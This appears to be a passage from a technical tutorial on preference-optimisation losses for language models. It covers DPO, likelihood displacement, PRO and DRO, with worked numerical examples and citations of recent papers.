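When we sum this over the response, the value at each intermediate text appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these values cancel. The value at the end is zero, which leaves only the value at the start, $V^*(s_0)$. The starting text is the prompt, so two responses to the same prompt share $V^*(s_0)$, and it cancels as before.

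This argument relies on the next text being the current text plus the chosen token, with nothing left to chance. In a conversation or an agent task, somebody else writes part of the text: a user replies, or a website returns a page. The model then chooses its words without knowing what will follow, so $V^*(s_{t+1})$ in the equation becomes an average over the possible replies. The sum over a whole trajectory $\tau$ (the complete record of one conversation) becomes

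$$\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)=\beta\sum_t\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t|s_t)}+V^*(s_0)+\text{luck}(\tau),$$

where the luck term adds up, over the replies, the value of the situation that arose minus the value expected beforehand. Two trajectories with the same start share $V^*(s_0)$ but not their luck.

A small change makes the cross-prompt example multi-turn. Suppose the model opens both conversations with the same message, and the user then asks either the easy question or the hard one with equal probability. The soft values after the two questions are 6.143 and 1.143, which average 3.643, so the luck terms are +2.5 and −2.5. They differ by 5, the same error as before, even though both conversations began with the same prompt.

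Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, address the failure to cancel by changing the penalty. Their penalty compares the policies' occupancy measures, meaning how often each policy reaches a state and takes a given action there, rather than the policies' choices at each state. An occupancy measure is one distribution over all state–action pairs, so it has one sum-to-one constraint and one constant, the same in every state. A ten-step trajectory still contains four more copies of that constant than a six-step one, so the method also has to normalise for length. They report that the resulting loss was effective on three datasets of agent tasks.

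Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues suggest that DPO could extend to multi-turn interaction. The two papers seem to disagree on this, but the difference is mostly explained by what produces the text between the model's turns. If the environment always returns the same output to the same input, as a calculator does, the values telescope and ordinary DPO on whole trajectories is sound, provided that the log-ratios cover only the tokens the model wrote. It is not sound with human users or a changing website. A simpler option is to compare two versions of the model's final turn after the same conversation. The whole history then serves as the prompt, but the model learns nothing about the earlier turns.

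### What "requires pairs" means

Although the published losses for DPO and its relatives require preference pairs, the cancellation needs only a difference between two responses to the same prompt, which can come from any source. Rafailov and colleagues used no human comparisons in their sentiment experiment. They sampled four completions for each of 25,000 openings of film reviews, scored them with a classifier and formed all six pairs per opening, for a total of 150,000 pairs.

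Converting scores into choices discards the size of the difference between them, which REBEL keeps by fitting the difference directly. REBEL can also use ties. If two answers to a mathematics problem are both correct and both score 1, the target margin is zero, which trains the model to keep their relative probabilities as they were under the reference. Basic DPO can't use this pair because it has no winner.

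A pairwise loss cannot directly use a log with only one rated response per prompt. Someone who has a scoring function can sample a second response to each prompt and score it, which provides the missing difference between two scores. This doesn't work for a user's thumbs-up, because the user is no longer there to rate a second response.

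## What a pairwise loss leaves undetermined

Adding the same constant to the log-ratios of both responses in a pair changes neither the margin nor the loss, because the constant cancels just as the soft value does. A comparison therefore determines how probable one response is relative to the other, but not how probable the two are together. *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2025) calls this likelihood underdetermination.

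Suppose raters in the three-response example compare only A with B, and prefer A 73.1% of the time. With $\beta=1$, the DPO loss is lowest when the margin is 1, which means $\pi(A)/\pi(B)=(0.5/0.3)\,e=4.53$. The optimal policy, which gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.433, 0.096 and 0.471, has this ratio. So does a policy with probabilities 0.045, 0.010 and 0.945, whose log-ratios for A and B are both lower by 2.26. The two policies have the same loss, but on the original objective the optimal policy scores 1.143 and the other scores 0.610, below the untrained reference's 0.9. Their losses would still be equal if C were the worst response instead of the best.

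More comparisons can determine the policy fully. If raters also compare C with B, they prefer C 88.1% of the time, which fixes $\pi(C)/\pi(B)$ at $(0.2/0.3)\,e^2=4.93$. The probabilities of A, B and C are then in the proportions 4.53 : 1 : 4.93, and because they sum to one, $\pi(B)=1/10.46=0.096$. This is the optimal policy, and finding it required neither computing $Z$ nor comparing A with C. In general, comparisons determine the policy if some chain of them links each response to every other.

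A typical preference dataset for a language model has one pair per prompt and leaves almost everything else the model could write uncompared, so the comparisons are far from linking all possible responses. Each group of linked responses has its own level, and the single constraint that probabilities sum to one can't fix all of these levels. Where they end up depends on the network and its training.

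### Preferred responses that become less likely

The level of the log-probabilities often drops during training. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call it *likelihood displacement* when the average log-probability of the preferred responses falls even as the loss falls. They cite six earlier papers reporting this. One of them, *Smaug* by Pal and colleagues (2024), attributes it to pairs of nearly identical texts.

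*On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) has a simple example. It records the average log-probabilities while DPO trains GPT-2 Medium, a small and old language model, on 100 pairs from Anthropic-HH, a public set of human comparisons:

| Epoch | Preferred | Rejected | Gap | Mean of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −247.2 | −258.9 | 11.7 | −253.1 |
| 100 | −280.5 | −334.5 | 54.0 | −307.5 |
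| 1000 | −308.3 | −436.9 | 128.6 | −372.6 |

The typical preferred response became less likely by a factor of more than $10^{26}$, although anyone who watched only the gap would think that training was going well. A thousand passes over 100 pairs is far more than anyone would use in practice, so the drop is exaggerated, but it is common for preferred responses to become less likely. *ACPO* (2026) reports that, in a model that handles images as well as text, the log-ratio of the preferred responses rose briefly under DPO and then declined along with that of the rejected ones.

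Razin and colleagues also produced the effect in a very small setting. They took prompts that ask the model whether it agrees with a statement, gave each a preferred and a rejected answer of one token, and fine-tuned three models of one to eight billion parameters on the preferred answers. They then ran DPO on a single prompt, repeating this for ten prompts. At its lowest point in training, the preferred token's probability had fallen by between 0.21 and 0.96 on average. In Llama-3-8B, trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but it moved to other spellings of the same word, which is harmless. In OLMo-1B, trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained. IPO gave similar results.

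Razin and colleagues also found the harmful kind in a more realistic experiment. They sampled two responses to each of a set of unsafe prompts, marked refusals as preferred, and trained with DPO to make the model refuse. On the training prompts, the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusal rates fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so most of the training lowered the probability of one refusal relative to another. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites four papers that found DPO made models worse at mathematics and reasoning. In those tasks, when a correct answer loses probability, there are few other correct answers that could gain it.

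### The missing level and the shared gradients

The literature gives two explanations for displacement. Guo and colleagues attribute it to the loss. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (Im, Danieli and colleagues, 2026) does too, and traces it to the cancelled partition function. Razin and colleagues attribute it to the way similar responses share gradients.

In the toy case, a model with an independent score for each response starts at the reference and is trained on A against B. Each gradient step raises A's score, lowers B's by the same amount and leaves C's unchanged. When the margin reaches 1, the softmax gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.683, 0.151 and 0.166. A has become more likely, as it always will in a model like this, because raising A's score by $\delta$ multiplies the softmax's numerator for A by $e^\delta$ and its denominator by less. The loss still does not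 depend on the level, so this lack of dependence permits displacement but does not cause it.

A language model's token scores are not independent. The model computes one vector, the hidden embedding, from the text so far, and each token's score is the inner product of this embedding with the token's own vector. In a simplified example, suppose these vectors have a single coordinate, with "Yes" at 1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −1.5, and that training moves only the hidden embedding. Raising "No" relative to "Never" then requires moving the embedding in the positive direction, since −1 is greater than −1.5. A step of one unit lowers the score of "No" by 1 and that of "Never" by 1.5, so the margin improves, but it also raises the score of "Yes" by 1.

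Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, give the general condition. Let $s_w$ and $s_l$ be the gradients of the two log-probabilities with respect to the model's parameters. For a small step on one pair, the DPO loss changes the log-probability of the preferred response in proportion to

$$\|s_w\|^2-\langle s_w,s_l\rangle.$$

The first term is the direct push upwards, and the second is the drag from pushing the rejected response down. The preferred response loses probability when the drag is larger, which requires the two gradients to point in similar directions and the rejected one to be longer. (The formula ignores the effect of other pairs, which can add to the drag.)

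Razin and colleagues derive a score with the same structure that takes less compute. They sum the hidden embeddings over each response, take the inner product of the two sums, and subtract the squared length of the preferred response's sum. To test the score, they sorted two public preference datasets by it and ran DPO separately on subsets of 512 pairs. On UltraFeedback, a large set of AI-rated responses, the change in the preferred responses' log-probability fell with every increase in the subset's score, from a gain in low-scoring subsets to a loss in high-scoring ones. Similarity of wording, the cause Pal and colleagues had suggested, did not predict these changes. The loss and its invariance were the same in every run, so they can't explain why log-probability rose in some subsets and fell in others. The refusal experiment also supports the score, since DPO no longer reduced the refusal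 rate when Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores (adjusted for length).

The missing level does explain why nothing stops the fall. Once the gradients have lowered the probabilities of both responses, no term in the loss brings them back up, and DPO's gradient fades as the margin grows, however improbable both responses have become. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) make this precise in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*. They delete from the penalty in the KL-penalised problem every response that does not appear in the data. The altered problem leads to exactly the same DPO loss, even though it has no penalty for moving probability to unseen responses. If some unseen response has a reward at least as high as the seen ones, every solution of the altered problem cuts each seen response to at most $1/e$, or about 37%, of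 its reference probability. Deleting C from the penalty in the toy case gives 0.068, 0.015 and 0.917, again with a ratio of 4.53 between A and B. This doesn't mean that training will reach such a solution, because the loss has many other minima.

Im and colleagues illustrate their account with a misleading example. In it, DPO lowers the "likelihoods" of two responses and leaves that of a third unchanged, and the third gains probability because the total has shrunk. But a softmax model has no such unnormalised likelihoods, as they point out when they introduce their method. The problem is that the loss doesn't specify how to divide probability between seen and unseen responses.

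### Proximalized Preference Optimization

Guo and colleagues try to put that information back, starting from the DPO loss itself. Suppose raters prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $p$, and write $\Delta$ for the margin. Since $\log\sigma(\Delta)=\Delta+\log\sigma(-\Delta)$, the average loss on this pair is

$$-p\log\sigma(\Delta)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-\Delta)=-\big(p-\tfrac12\big)\Delta-\tfrac12\log\sigma(\Delta)-\tfrac12\log\sigma(-\Delta).$$

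The term $-(p-\tfrac12)\Delta$ contains everything the raters contributed. The rest doesn't depend on $p$ and is smallest at $\Delta=0$. Apart from a constant, it is the KL divergence between a fair coin and a coin that lands heads with probability $\sigma(\Delta)$, written $\mathrm{KL}(\tfrac12\,\|\,\sigma(\Delta))$ below. Averaging over opponents turns $p$ into a win rate, as in the derivation of IPO. For pairs drawn from the sampling distribution $\mu$, the loss therefore has the same gradient as

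$$-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[s(y)\log\pi(y|x)\big]+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y_1,y_2\sim\mu}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\tfrac12\,\|\,\sigma(\Delta_\pi(y_1,y_2))\big)\Big],$$

where $s(y)$ is the win rate of $y$ minus one half. Guo and colleagues call the two parts the optimiser and the regulariser. The optimiser handles responses one at a time, so a thumbs-up or a rating can take the place of $s(y)$.

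The scores $s(y)$ average zero, so an equal shift of all the log-probabilities in the data cancels in the optimiser, and only the regulariser can set their overall level. A regulariser computed from A and B alone depends only on their margin, and adding it to the optimiser gives ordinary DPO. But the regulariser needs no labels, so it can also include pairs that nobody compared, such as A and C, and draw their margins towards zero. In effect, this adds an artificial tie between each labelled response and every unlabelled one, which links responses that the comparisons left unconnected.

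Guo and colleagues prove that, with the full regulariser, any optimum gives all unlabelled responses the same ratio of trained to reference probability. The ratio is higher for labelled responses with positive scores and lower for those with negative scores. If a prompt has only one preferred response, that response must therefore become more likely than under the reference. Otherwise its ratio would be at most one, every other ratio would be below one, and the probabilities could not sum to one. An optimum exists if the coefficient on the regulariser, $\alpha$, is large enough.

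The full regulariser runs over all pairs of possible responses, which makes it as intractable as $Z$. Proximalized Preference Optimization (PRO) therefore groups the unlabelled responses into one "hyper response", whose probability is trivial to compute as one minus the sum of the labelled ones. In the toy case the hyper response is just C. With equal weight on the three pairs, the loss is lowest when A, B and C have probabilities 0.621, 0.198 and 0.181. The level is now determined and A has gained, but this is not the optimal policy. The artificial ties shrink the margin between A and B from 1 to 0.63, and C declines slightly, whereas the optimal policy would more than double it. No loss could do better on C without data about it. PRO removes the underdetermination by setting the level near the reference, but it does not find $V^*(x)$.

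With real responses the approximation becomes cruder. A response of several hundred tokens has such a tiny probability that the hyper response has a probability of almost exactly one under both policies, and a log-ratio of almost exactly zero. Guo and colleagues set it to zero in all the experiments they report. What they tested on pairs is therefore the DPO loss plus a penalty that pulls each response's own log-ratio towards zero. For a pair with one clear winner, this loss is lowest when $\beta$ times the log-ratio is 0.756 for the preferred response and −0.756 for the other. (Methods that convert rewards to quantiles also give each response an absolute target. Anyone implementing PRO should note that the paper's appendix prints the pairwise loss without its minus sign.)

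On Mistral-7B with UltraFeedback, the preferred responses' log-ratios rose and then declined steadily under DPO, but stayed positive under PRO. With the best result taken for each method over a range of $\beta$, pairwise PRO scored 29.0% on IFEval, a test of following instructions, and DPO scored 19.2%. On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges open-ended answers, the length-adjusted win rate was 20.2% for PRO and 18.4% for DPO. DPO scored slightly higher on ARC, a set of school science questions, with 61.8% against 61.3%.

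These comparisons support PRO as a method more than they support the diagnosis. Guo and colleagues treat growing response length as a symptom of underdetermination, and in their runs on Pythia-6.9B, length grew sharply under DPO but not under PRO. However, it also rose from 113.6 to 235.6 under KTO, which scores responses singly and should not have this problem. They suggest that length grew under KTO for a different reason, because the loss's gradient is flat far from zero.

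PRO's performance depends heavily on the strength of its regulariser. When Guo and colleagues discarded 99% of the desirable examples from a version of Anthropic-HH with thumbs-up or thumbs-down labels, PRO's win rate against the dataset's preferred responses rose from 5.6% at $\alpha=2.5$ to 57.2% at $\alpha=17.5$. Raising $\beta$ a hundredfold did not have this effect, because $\beta$ controls how quickly the regulariser strengthens as the margin grows, while $\alpha$ controls its maximum strength.

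### Simpler repairs

The most common fix is to add a supervised term, $-\lambda\log\pi(y_w|x)$, which rewards giving the preferred response a high probability. This directly opposes the fall in that probability, but sets no limit on the increase. In the toy case, if a policy gives C any probability, scaling up the probabilities of A and B by the same factor keeps the DPO loss constant and lowers the new term, so the optimum gives C zero probability, whatever its reward. In a real network, shared parameters and limited training time prevent anything so extreme, though Chen and colleagues found that CPO, a loss with a term of this kind, often raised the probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses together. In the refusal experiment, the supervised term prevented the drop in refusals, but filtering the data raised the refusal rate further.

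Im and colleagues instead penalise changes in the total probability of the pair. Their penalty is the squared logarithm of the ratio of the pair's total under the policy to its total under the reference. They first take the geometric mean of each response's token probabilities, so that the values for long responses don't vanish. They report relative gains of more than 20% on AlpacaEval 2 and more than 9% on general benchmarks with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Here too the level comes from the reference. A and B together have probability 0.8 under the reference, and the penalty holds them there, although they should have 0.529 at the optimum.

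The table shows where each approach leads if the data compare only A and B:

| Training loss | $\pi(A)$ | $\pi(B)$ | $\pi(C)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal policy, for comparison | 0.433 | 0.096 | 0.471 |
| DPO, independent scores | 0.683 | 0.151 | 0.166 |
| DPO plus supervised term, $\lambda=0.1$ | 0.832 | 0.168 | 0 |
| DPO plus pair-total penalty | 0.655 | 0.145 | 0.200 |
| PRO, pairwise | 0.621 | 0.198 | 0.181 |

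Other repairs leave the level undetermined but change the training dynamics. Pipano and colleagues replace the KL penalty with an f-divergence whose generating function, $f(u)=\tfrac12(\log u)^2$, has its minimum at $u=1$ rather than $1/e$, so their argument for displacement no longer applies. They describe the resulting loss as competitive with DPO. Chen and colleagues rescale the gradients of the two responses so that the rejected response's gradient doesn't overwhelm the chosen one's. With this change, DPO's average over six benchmarks rose from 24.3 to 36.4 on Mistral-7B, but only from 44.8 to 45.3 on Qwen2.5-7B. The Mistral gain was large because the unmodified DPO run had failed, scoring 22.7% on ARC, about what guessing among four answers would achieve.

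### What to log

Anyone training with a pairwise loss should log the mean log-ratios of the preferred and rejected responses as separate curves. The difference between the curves, multiplied by $\beta$, is the mean margin. The loss already tracks the margin but not the level, which is the average of the two curves. Logging both curves on held-out pairs as well helps show whether the model is only distorting the probabilities of the texts it trained on.

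The curve for the preferred responses can fall even when training succeeds, since even the optimal policy in the toy case makes A less likely than the reference does. Some decline is also expected in general if the responses in the data are samples from the reference policy, because their average log-ratio then estimates $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, which can't be positive by Gibbs' inequality. At the optimum, $\beta$ times this average equals the mean reward minus $V^*(x)$, so the right amount of decline depends on $V^*(x)$, which the pairwise loss cancels.

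It is therefore worth sampling from the model whenever the preferred curve falls, to see which responses have gained probability. The lowest token log-ratio in each response is a useful third curve to plot. Im and colleagues found that most tokens in a DPO-trained Llama model had log-ratios between −2.5 and 2.5, while the lowest in each response was typically around −10. A few tokens therefore accounted for much of the fall.

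## Why a loss on single responses fails without the normaliser

Much of the feedback on language models concerns one response at a time. A user gives a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, a customer leaves a rating, or a program runs tests on code. Each example is a triple of a prompt, a response and a number. Richemond and colleagues argue that such data are cheaper and much more abundant than preference pairs, which usually come from paid raters. But a triple gives only one equation, in which the reward equals $\beta$ times the log-ratio plus $V^*(x)$, and there is no second equation for the same prompt to subtract from it to cancel $V^*(x)$.

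How much a thumbs-up should raise a response's probability depends on the missing normaliser. If a thumbs-up counts as 1, a thumbs-down counts as 0, and a fraction $p$ of the reference policy's responses to a prompt earn a thumbs-up, the normaliser is $Z=1-p+p\,e^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta=1$ and $p=0.9$, the soft value $\beta\log Z$ is 0.935, so the optimal policy makes each approved response 7% more likely than under the reference and each rejected one 61% less likely. With $p=0.1$, the soft value is 0.159, so each approved response becomes 2.3 times as likely and each rejected one only 15% less likely.

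### The squared residual as a loss

Direct Reward Optimisation (DRO), the method that Richemond and colleagues propose, squares the residual and averages it over the data:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,V)=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\mu}\left[\left(r(x,y)-V(x)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right)^2\right].$$

Here $\mu$ is again the sampling distribution. REBEL squares the difference between two residuals, so $V(x)$ cancels, but it remains in the loss on single responses. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) also notes that a plain squared distance between rewards and scaled log-ratios does not remove $\log Z(x)$.

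The DRO paper's appendix on cancellation reverses the sign of $V$; the main text has the correct sign for implementing this loss. The error doesn't affect the appendix's result, because $V$ cancels from a pair with either sign. It would also matter little if $V$ were learned, since the learned function would converge to $-V^*$. But someone who computed $V^*$ separately and inserted it with the wrong sign would train towards the wrong policy.

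### Why the optimum is unique

DRO's first theorem is that $(\pi^*,V^*)$ minimises the loss, and is the only pair that does if $\mu$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ have the same support, meaning that they can produce exactly the same responses. The pair minimises the loss because the loss is never negative and every residual is zero at $(\pi^*,V^*)$.

For the second half, suppose that another pair $(\tilde\pi,\tilde V)$ also has zero loss. An average of squares is zero only if every square with positive weight is zero, so the residual is zero for every response that $\mu$ can produce. By the assumption on support, these are all the responses that the reference can produce, so under $\tilde\pi$ each of them has the target probability that $\tilde V$ gives it. These targets add up to $\exp((V^*(x)-\tilde V(x))/\beta)$, and the probabilities of a policy add up to one. Therefore $\tilde V=V^*$, and the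 targets are the probabilities under $\pi^*$. Only this last step uses the sum-to-one constraint, and nothing else in the argument determines $V$.

The model's softmax already enforces the constraint, so the training code doesn't have to. Richemond and colleagues point out that one can therefore train the policy and $V$ as two separate functions, without building in the relation between them.

The assumption about support matters because the sum has to include every response. With data on only A and B, the loss in the three-response example was zero at $V=2$ even though the policy was wrong, and the same can happen at any $V$ above 0.506 except the correct value, 1.143.

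Zhang shows that the optimum is the same for any sampling distribution that covers every response, and that it stays the same if each response is given its own positive weight, such as one divided by its length. The log-ratio inside the square must remain a sum over the tokens. Both results depend on having the right $V$.

### Fitting a policy to a wrong value

Suppose now that $V(x)$ is fixed at some wrong number and only the policy can change. The residuals cannot all be zero, because the targets don't sum to one. Richemond and colleagues find the best compromise with a Lagrange multiplier. For a single prompt, write $t(y)$ for the residual of response $y$ and minimise

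$$\tfrac12\sum_y\mu(y|x)\,t(y)^2+\lambda_{\text{fit}}\Big(\sum_y\pi(y|x)-1\Big).$$

Changing $\pi(y|x)$ affects only the residual of $y$, whose derivative is $-\beta/\pi(y|x)$. Setting the derivative of the whole expression to zero gives

$$\lambda_{\text{fit}}=\beta\,\frac{\mu(y|x)}{\pi(y|x)}\,t(y)\qquad\text{for every } y.$$

To find the multiplier, multiply both sides by $\pi(y|x)$ and sum over responses. The probabilities on the left add up to one, and those on the right cancel, which leaves

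$$\lambda_{\text{fit}}=\beta\sum_y\mu(y|x)\,t(y)=\beta\big(V^\pi(x)-V(x)\big),$$

where

$$V^\pi(x)=\sum_y\mu(y|x)\,r(x,y)\;-\;\beta\sum_y\mu(y|x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}.$$

$V^\pi$ is the mean, over the data, of the reward minus $\beta$ times the log-ratio. Because a mean minimises squared error, $V^\pi$ is also the value that minimises the loss when the policy is held fixed. At the optimal policy, the reward minus $\beta$ times the log-ratio is the same for every response, so $V^{\pi^*}=V^*$ for any $\mu$.

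Putting the multiplier back into the condition for each response gives the fitted policy, $\pi_V$:

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi_V(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}=r(x,y)-\left[V(x)+\frac{\pi_V(y|x)}{\mu(y|x)}\big(V^{\pi_V}(x)-V(x)\big)\right].$$

At the true optimum, the term in brackets would equal $V^*(x)$ for every response. Here its value differs between responses, depending on how likely each response is under the fitted policy compared with the data. These differences change the ratios between probabilities as well as their overall level.

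The multiplier of the fitting problem depends on the rewards, the reference policy, $\beta$, $\mu$ and the chosen $V$. The multiplier from the derivation of $\pi^*$, which is $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta$, depends only on the first three. The fitting multiplier is zero when $V=V^*$, positive when $V$ is too low, and negative when $V$ is too high. If $V$ is too low, the targets add up to more than one, and the extra term in the bracket must lower them.

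### Leaving the constant out

The simplest wrong value is $V=0$, which is what one gets by forgetting the normaliser. Take the three-response example with $\beta=1$ and with the reference policy as the source of the data. Write $u$ for the ratio $\pi_V/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and $m$ for $V^{\pi_V}-V$. The condition for each response is then

$$\log u+m\,u=r.$$

For any positive $m$, this has one solution for each reward, and a larger $m$ makes all the solutions smaller. One can therefore adjust $m$ until the three probabilities add up to one, which happens at $m=0.964$:

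| Response | Reward | Target with $V=0$ | Fitted probability | Log-ratio | Residual | $\pi^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1.359 | 0.509 | 0.018 | 0.982 | 0.433 |
| B | 0 | 0.300 | 0.172 | −0.554 | 0.554 | 0.096 |
| C | 2 | 1.478 | 0.318 | 0.465 | 1.535 | 0.471 |

As a check, the average residual under the reference probabilities is $0.5\times0.982+0.3\times0.554+0.2\times1.535=0.964$, which equals $m$. In *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) solve the fitting problem exactly for one fixed value, the mean reward. Their solution uses the Lambert function $W$, the inverse of $w\,e^w$. With $V=0$ and $\beta=1$, this solution becomes $u=W(m\,e^{r})/m$, which gives the same answer.

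The fitted policy makes A the most likely response although C is the best one. Dividing the three targets by their total, 3.137, would have given $\pi^*$ exactly, but the squared loss does not shrink them all by the same factor. Lowering the log-probability of a response by a small amount frees probability in proportion to $\pi(y|x)$ and raises the loss in proportion to $\mu(y|x)$ times the residual. The loss is therefore minimised with the largest residual where $\pi/\mu$ is largest, which is at C. C's log-ratio is 1.019 above B's, when the difference should be 2.

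The fitted policy scores 1.084 on the original objective, compared with 1.143 for the optimum and 0.9 for the untrained reference. Training therefore achieves about three quarters of the possible gain even without the constant. The shortfall could be much greater with a smaller $\beta$ or a wider spread of rewards.

DRO's first proposition limits the damage. For every response,

$$\left|\log\frac{\pi_V(y|x)}{\pi^*(y|x)}\right|\le\frac{2}{\beta}\,\max_{y'}\left|\big(V^{\pi_V}(x)-V(x)\big)\left(1-\frac{\pi_V(y'|x)}{\mu(y'|x)}\right)\right|.$$

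In the example, C has the largest value on the right-hand side, $0.964\times0.592=0.571$, and doubling it gives a bound of 1.142. The largest actual error is B's, $\log(0.172/0.096)=0.589$. The proposition therefore guarantees that no probability is wrong by more than a factor of 3.1, and the worst one is wrong by a factor of 1.8. The bound shows that the error depends on how far $V$ is from $V^{\pi_V}$ and how far the fitted policy is from the source of the data. It can't be used to plan a training run, because the fitted policy appears on both sides.

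If the second distance is zero, the first does not matter. When the data come from $\pi^*$ itself, the fit with $V=0$ recovers $\pi^*$ exactly. All the residuals are then 1.143, and no rearrangement of the probabilities would reduce the loss. The same wrong value gives yet another policy if the data contain the three responses equally often:

| $V$ | Source of the data | $V^{\pi_V}-V$ | $\pi(A)$ | $\pi(B)$ | $\pi(C)$ | Objective |
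|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.143 | Any with full coverage | 0 | 0.433 | 0.096 | 0.471 | 1.143 |
| 0 | Reference policy | 0.964 | 0.509 | 0.172 | 0.318 | 1.084 |
| 0 | Uniform | 1.001 | 0.404 | 0.177 | 0.419 | 1.112 |
| 0 | $\pi^*$ | 1.143 | 0.433 | 0.096 | 0.471 | 1.143 |
| 2 | Reference policy | −0.353 | 0.214 | 0.043 | 0.743 | 0.990 |

In the last row $V$ is too high and the error goes the other way, with far too much probability on C. Xu and colleagues point out that, when the data come from the reference policy, fitting to a wrong value solves the original problem with an extra penalty of $(V^{\pi_V}-V)/2$ times the chi-squared divergence from the reference. If $V$ is too low, this penalty discourages large increases in probability, so the policy moves less than it should. If $V$ is too high, the coefficient is negative and the term favours large increases.

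### Why $V$ is more than a baseline

Readers who know reinforcement learning may find all this surprising, because subtracting a number from the reward is a standard trick there and is supposed to be harmless. REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm, samples responses from the current policy and multiplies $\nabla\log\pi(y|x)$ by the reward minus some number $b(x)$, called a baseline. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) includes the usual one-line proof that the baseline does not bias the gradient:

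$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[b(x)\nabla\log\pi(y|x)\big]=b(x)\,\nabla\sum_y\pi(y|x)=b(x)\,\nabla 1=0.$$

This again works because the probabilities sum to one. The baseline still affects the variance of the gradient, and *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2013) defines the best baseline as the one that minimises it.

The gradient of the DRO loss looks almost the same:

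$$-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\left[\left(r(x,y)-V(x)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right)\nabla\log\pi(y|x)\right].$$

If $\mu$ were always the current policy, $V$ would drop out on average, and what remained would be $-\beta$ times the gradient of the original KL-penalised objective. But logged responses are off-policy, and under $\mu$ the average of $\nabla\log\pi$ is generally not zero. As Richemond and colleagues stress, removing $V$ or replacing it with another function then biases the update. (The penalty changes too. Off-policy, the squared log-ratio in the loss no longer has the same gradient as the KL divergence.)

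Expanding the square shows what the bias does. Write the residual as its correct value plus the error $V^*-V$. For one prompt, the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,V)=\mathcal{L}(\pi,V^*)+\beta\,\big(V^*(x)-V(x)\big)\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi)+\text{constant}.$$

Minimising $\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi)$ is supervised fine-tuning on the logged responses, because it raises their average log-probability regardless of their rewards. A $V$ that is too low therefore adds imitation of the data to the correct loss, and a $V$ that is too high subtracts it. Zhang gives the equivalent statement for gradients, that an error in the normaliser adds that error times the average of $\nabla\log\pi$ over the data. With thumbs-up data and $V=0$, every rejected response has reward 0 and a target log-ratio of 0, so the loss trains the model to keep its bad responses as likely as they were.

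The bias may not appear at first. If the reference policy generated the responses and training starts from that policy, then $\pi=\mu$ at the first step and $V$ has no effect on the expected gradient. The bias grows as the policy moves away from the reference. If another model or a person wrote the responses, the bias is present from the start.

Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026) generalise the argument in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*. They consider updates that multiply $\nabla\log\pi$ by a penalised reward minus a baseline, with an optional weight on each response, and ask when such an update leaves $\pi^*$ unchanged. At $\pi^*$, the reward minus $\beta$ times the log-ratio equals $V^*(x)$ for every response, so subtracting a baseline $b(x)$ always leaves $V^*(x)-b(x)$. The expected update is therefore zero only if $b=V^*$, or if the weighted average of $\nabla\log\pi^*$ is zero, which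 requires weights proportional to $\pi^*/\mu$.

The second kind of weight, called an importance weight, makes off-policy data behave like on-policy data. Each response's weight is a product with one factor per token, and its variance typically grows exponentially with length. This makes importance weights impractical for long responses, so the remaining option is to use the soft value.

In the example, suppose the policy is already at the optimum $\pi^*$ and training continues with $V=0$ on data from the reference. If the model has an independent score for each response, the expected push on each score is 1.143 times the response's reference probability minus its optimal probability, which is +0.076 for A, +0.234 for B and −0.310 for C. The update makes the worst response more likely and the best one less likely.

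A wrong baseline can still be useful. When the data cover only some of the possible responses, even the correct $V$ does not stop the policy from moving probability to responses nobody scored. Cao and colleagues show that deliberately shifting the baseline by a constant makes training more cautious in this case. With the shift, their guarantee requires the data to cover only the comparison policy, rather than every policy the model could represent. The expansion of the loss suggests that this helps because lowering $V$ adds a pull towards the responses in the data. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) reports a related effect in a method that truncates importance weights, where a baseline of one sign acts like a soft KL penalty and a baseline of the other sign makes the policy more deterministic. In both cases the baseline changes which policy training leads to, so it should be chosen as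 carefully as $\beta$.

### One response per prompt does not identify the value

Fitting $V$ as a free variable in the loss, the obvious remedy given DRO's theorem, fails on the data the method was meant for. The theorem concerns an average over all the responses to a prompt, but logged data usually contain only one response per prompt. In that case, $\mu$ is in effect concentrated on that response, and the theorem's assumption about support does not hold.

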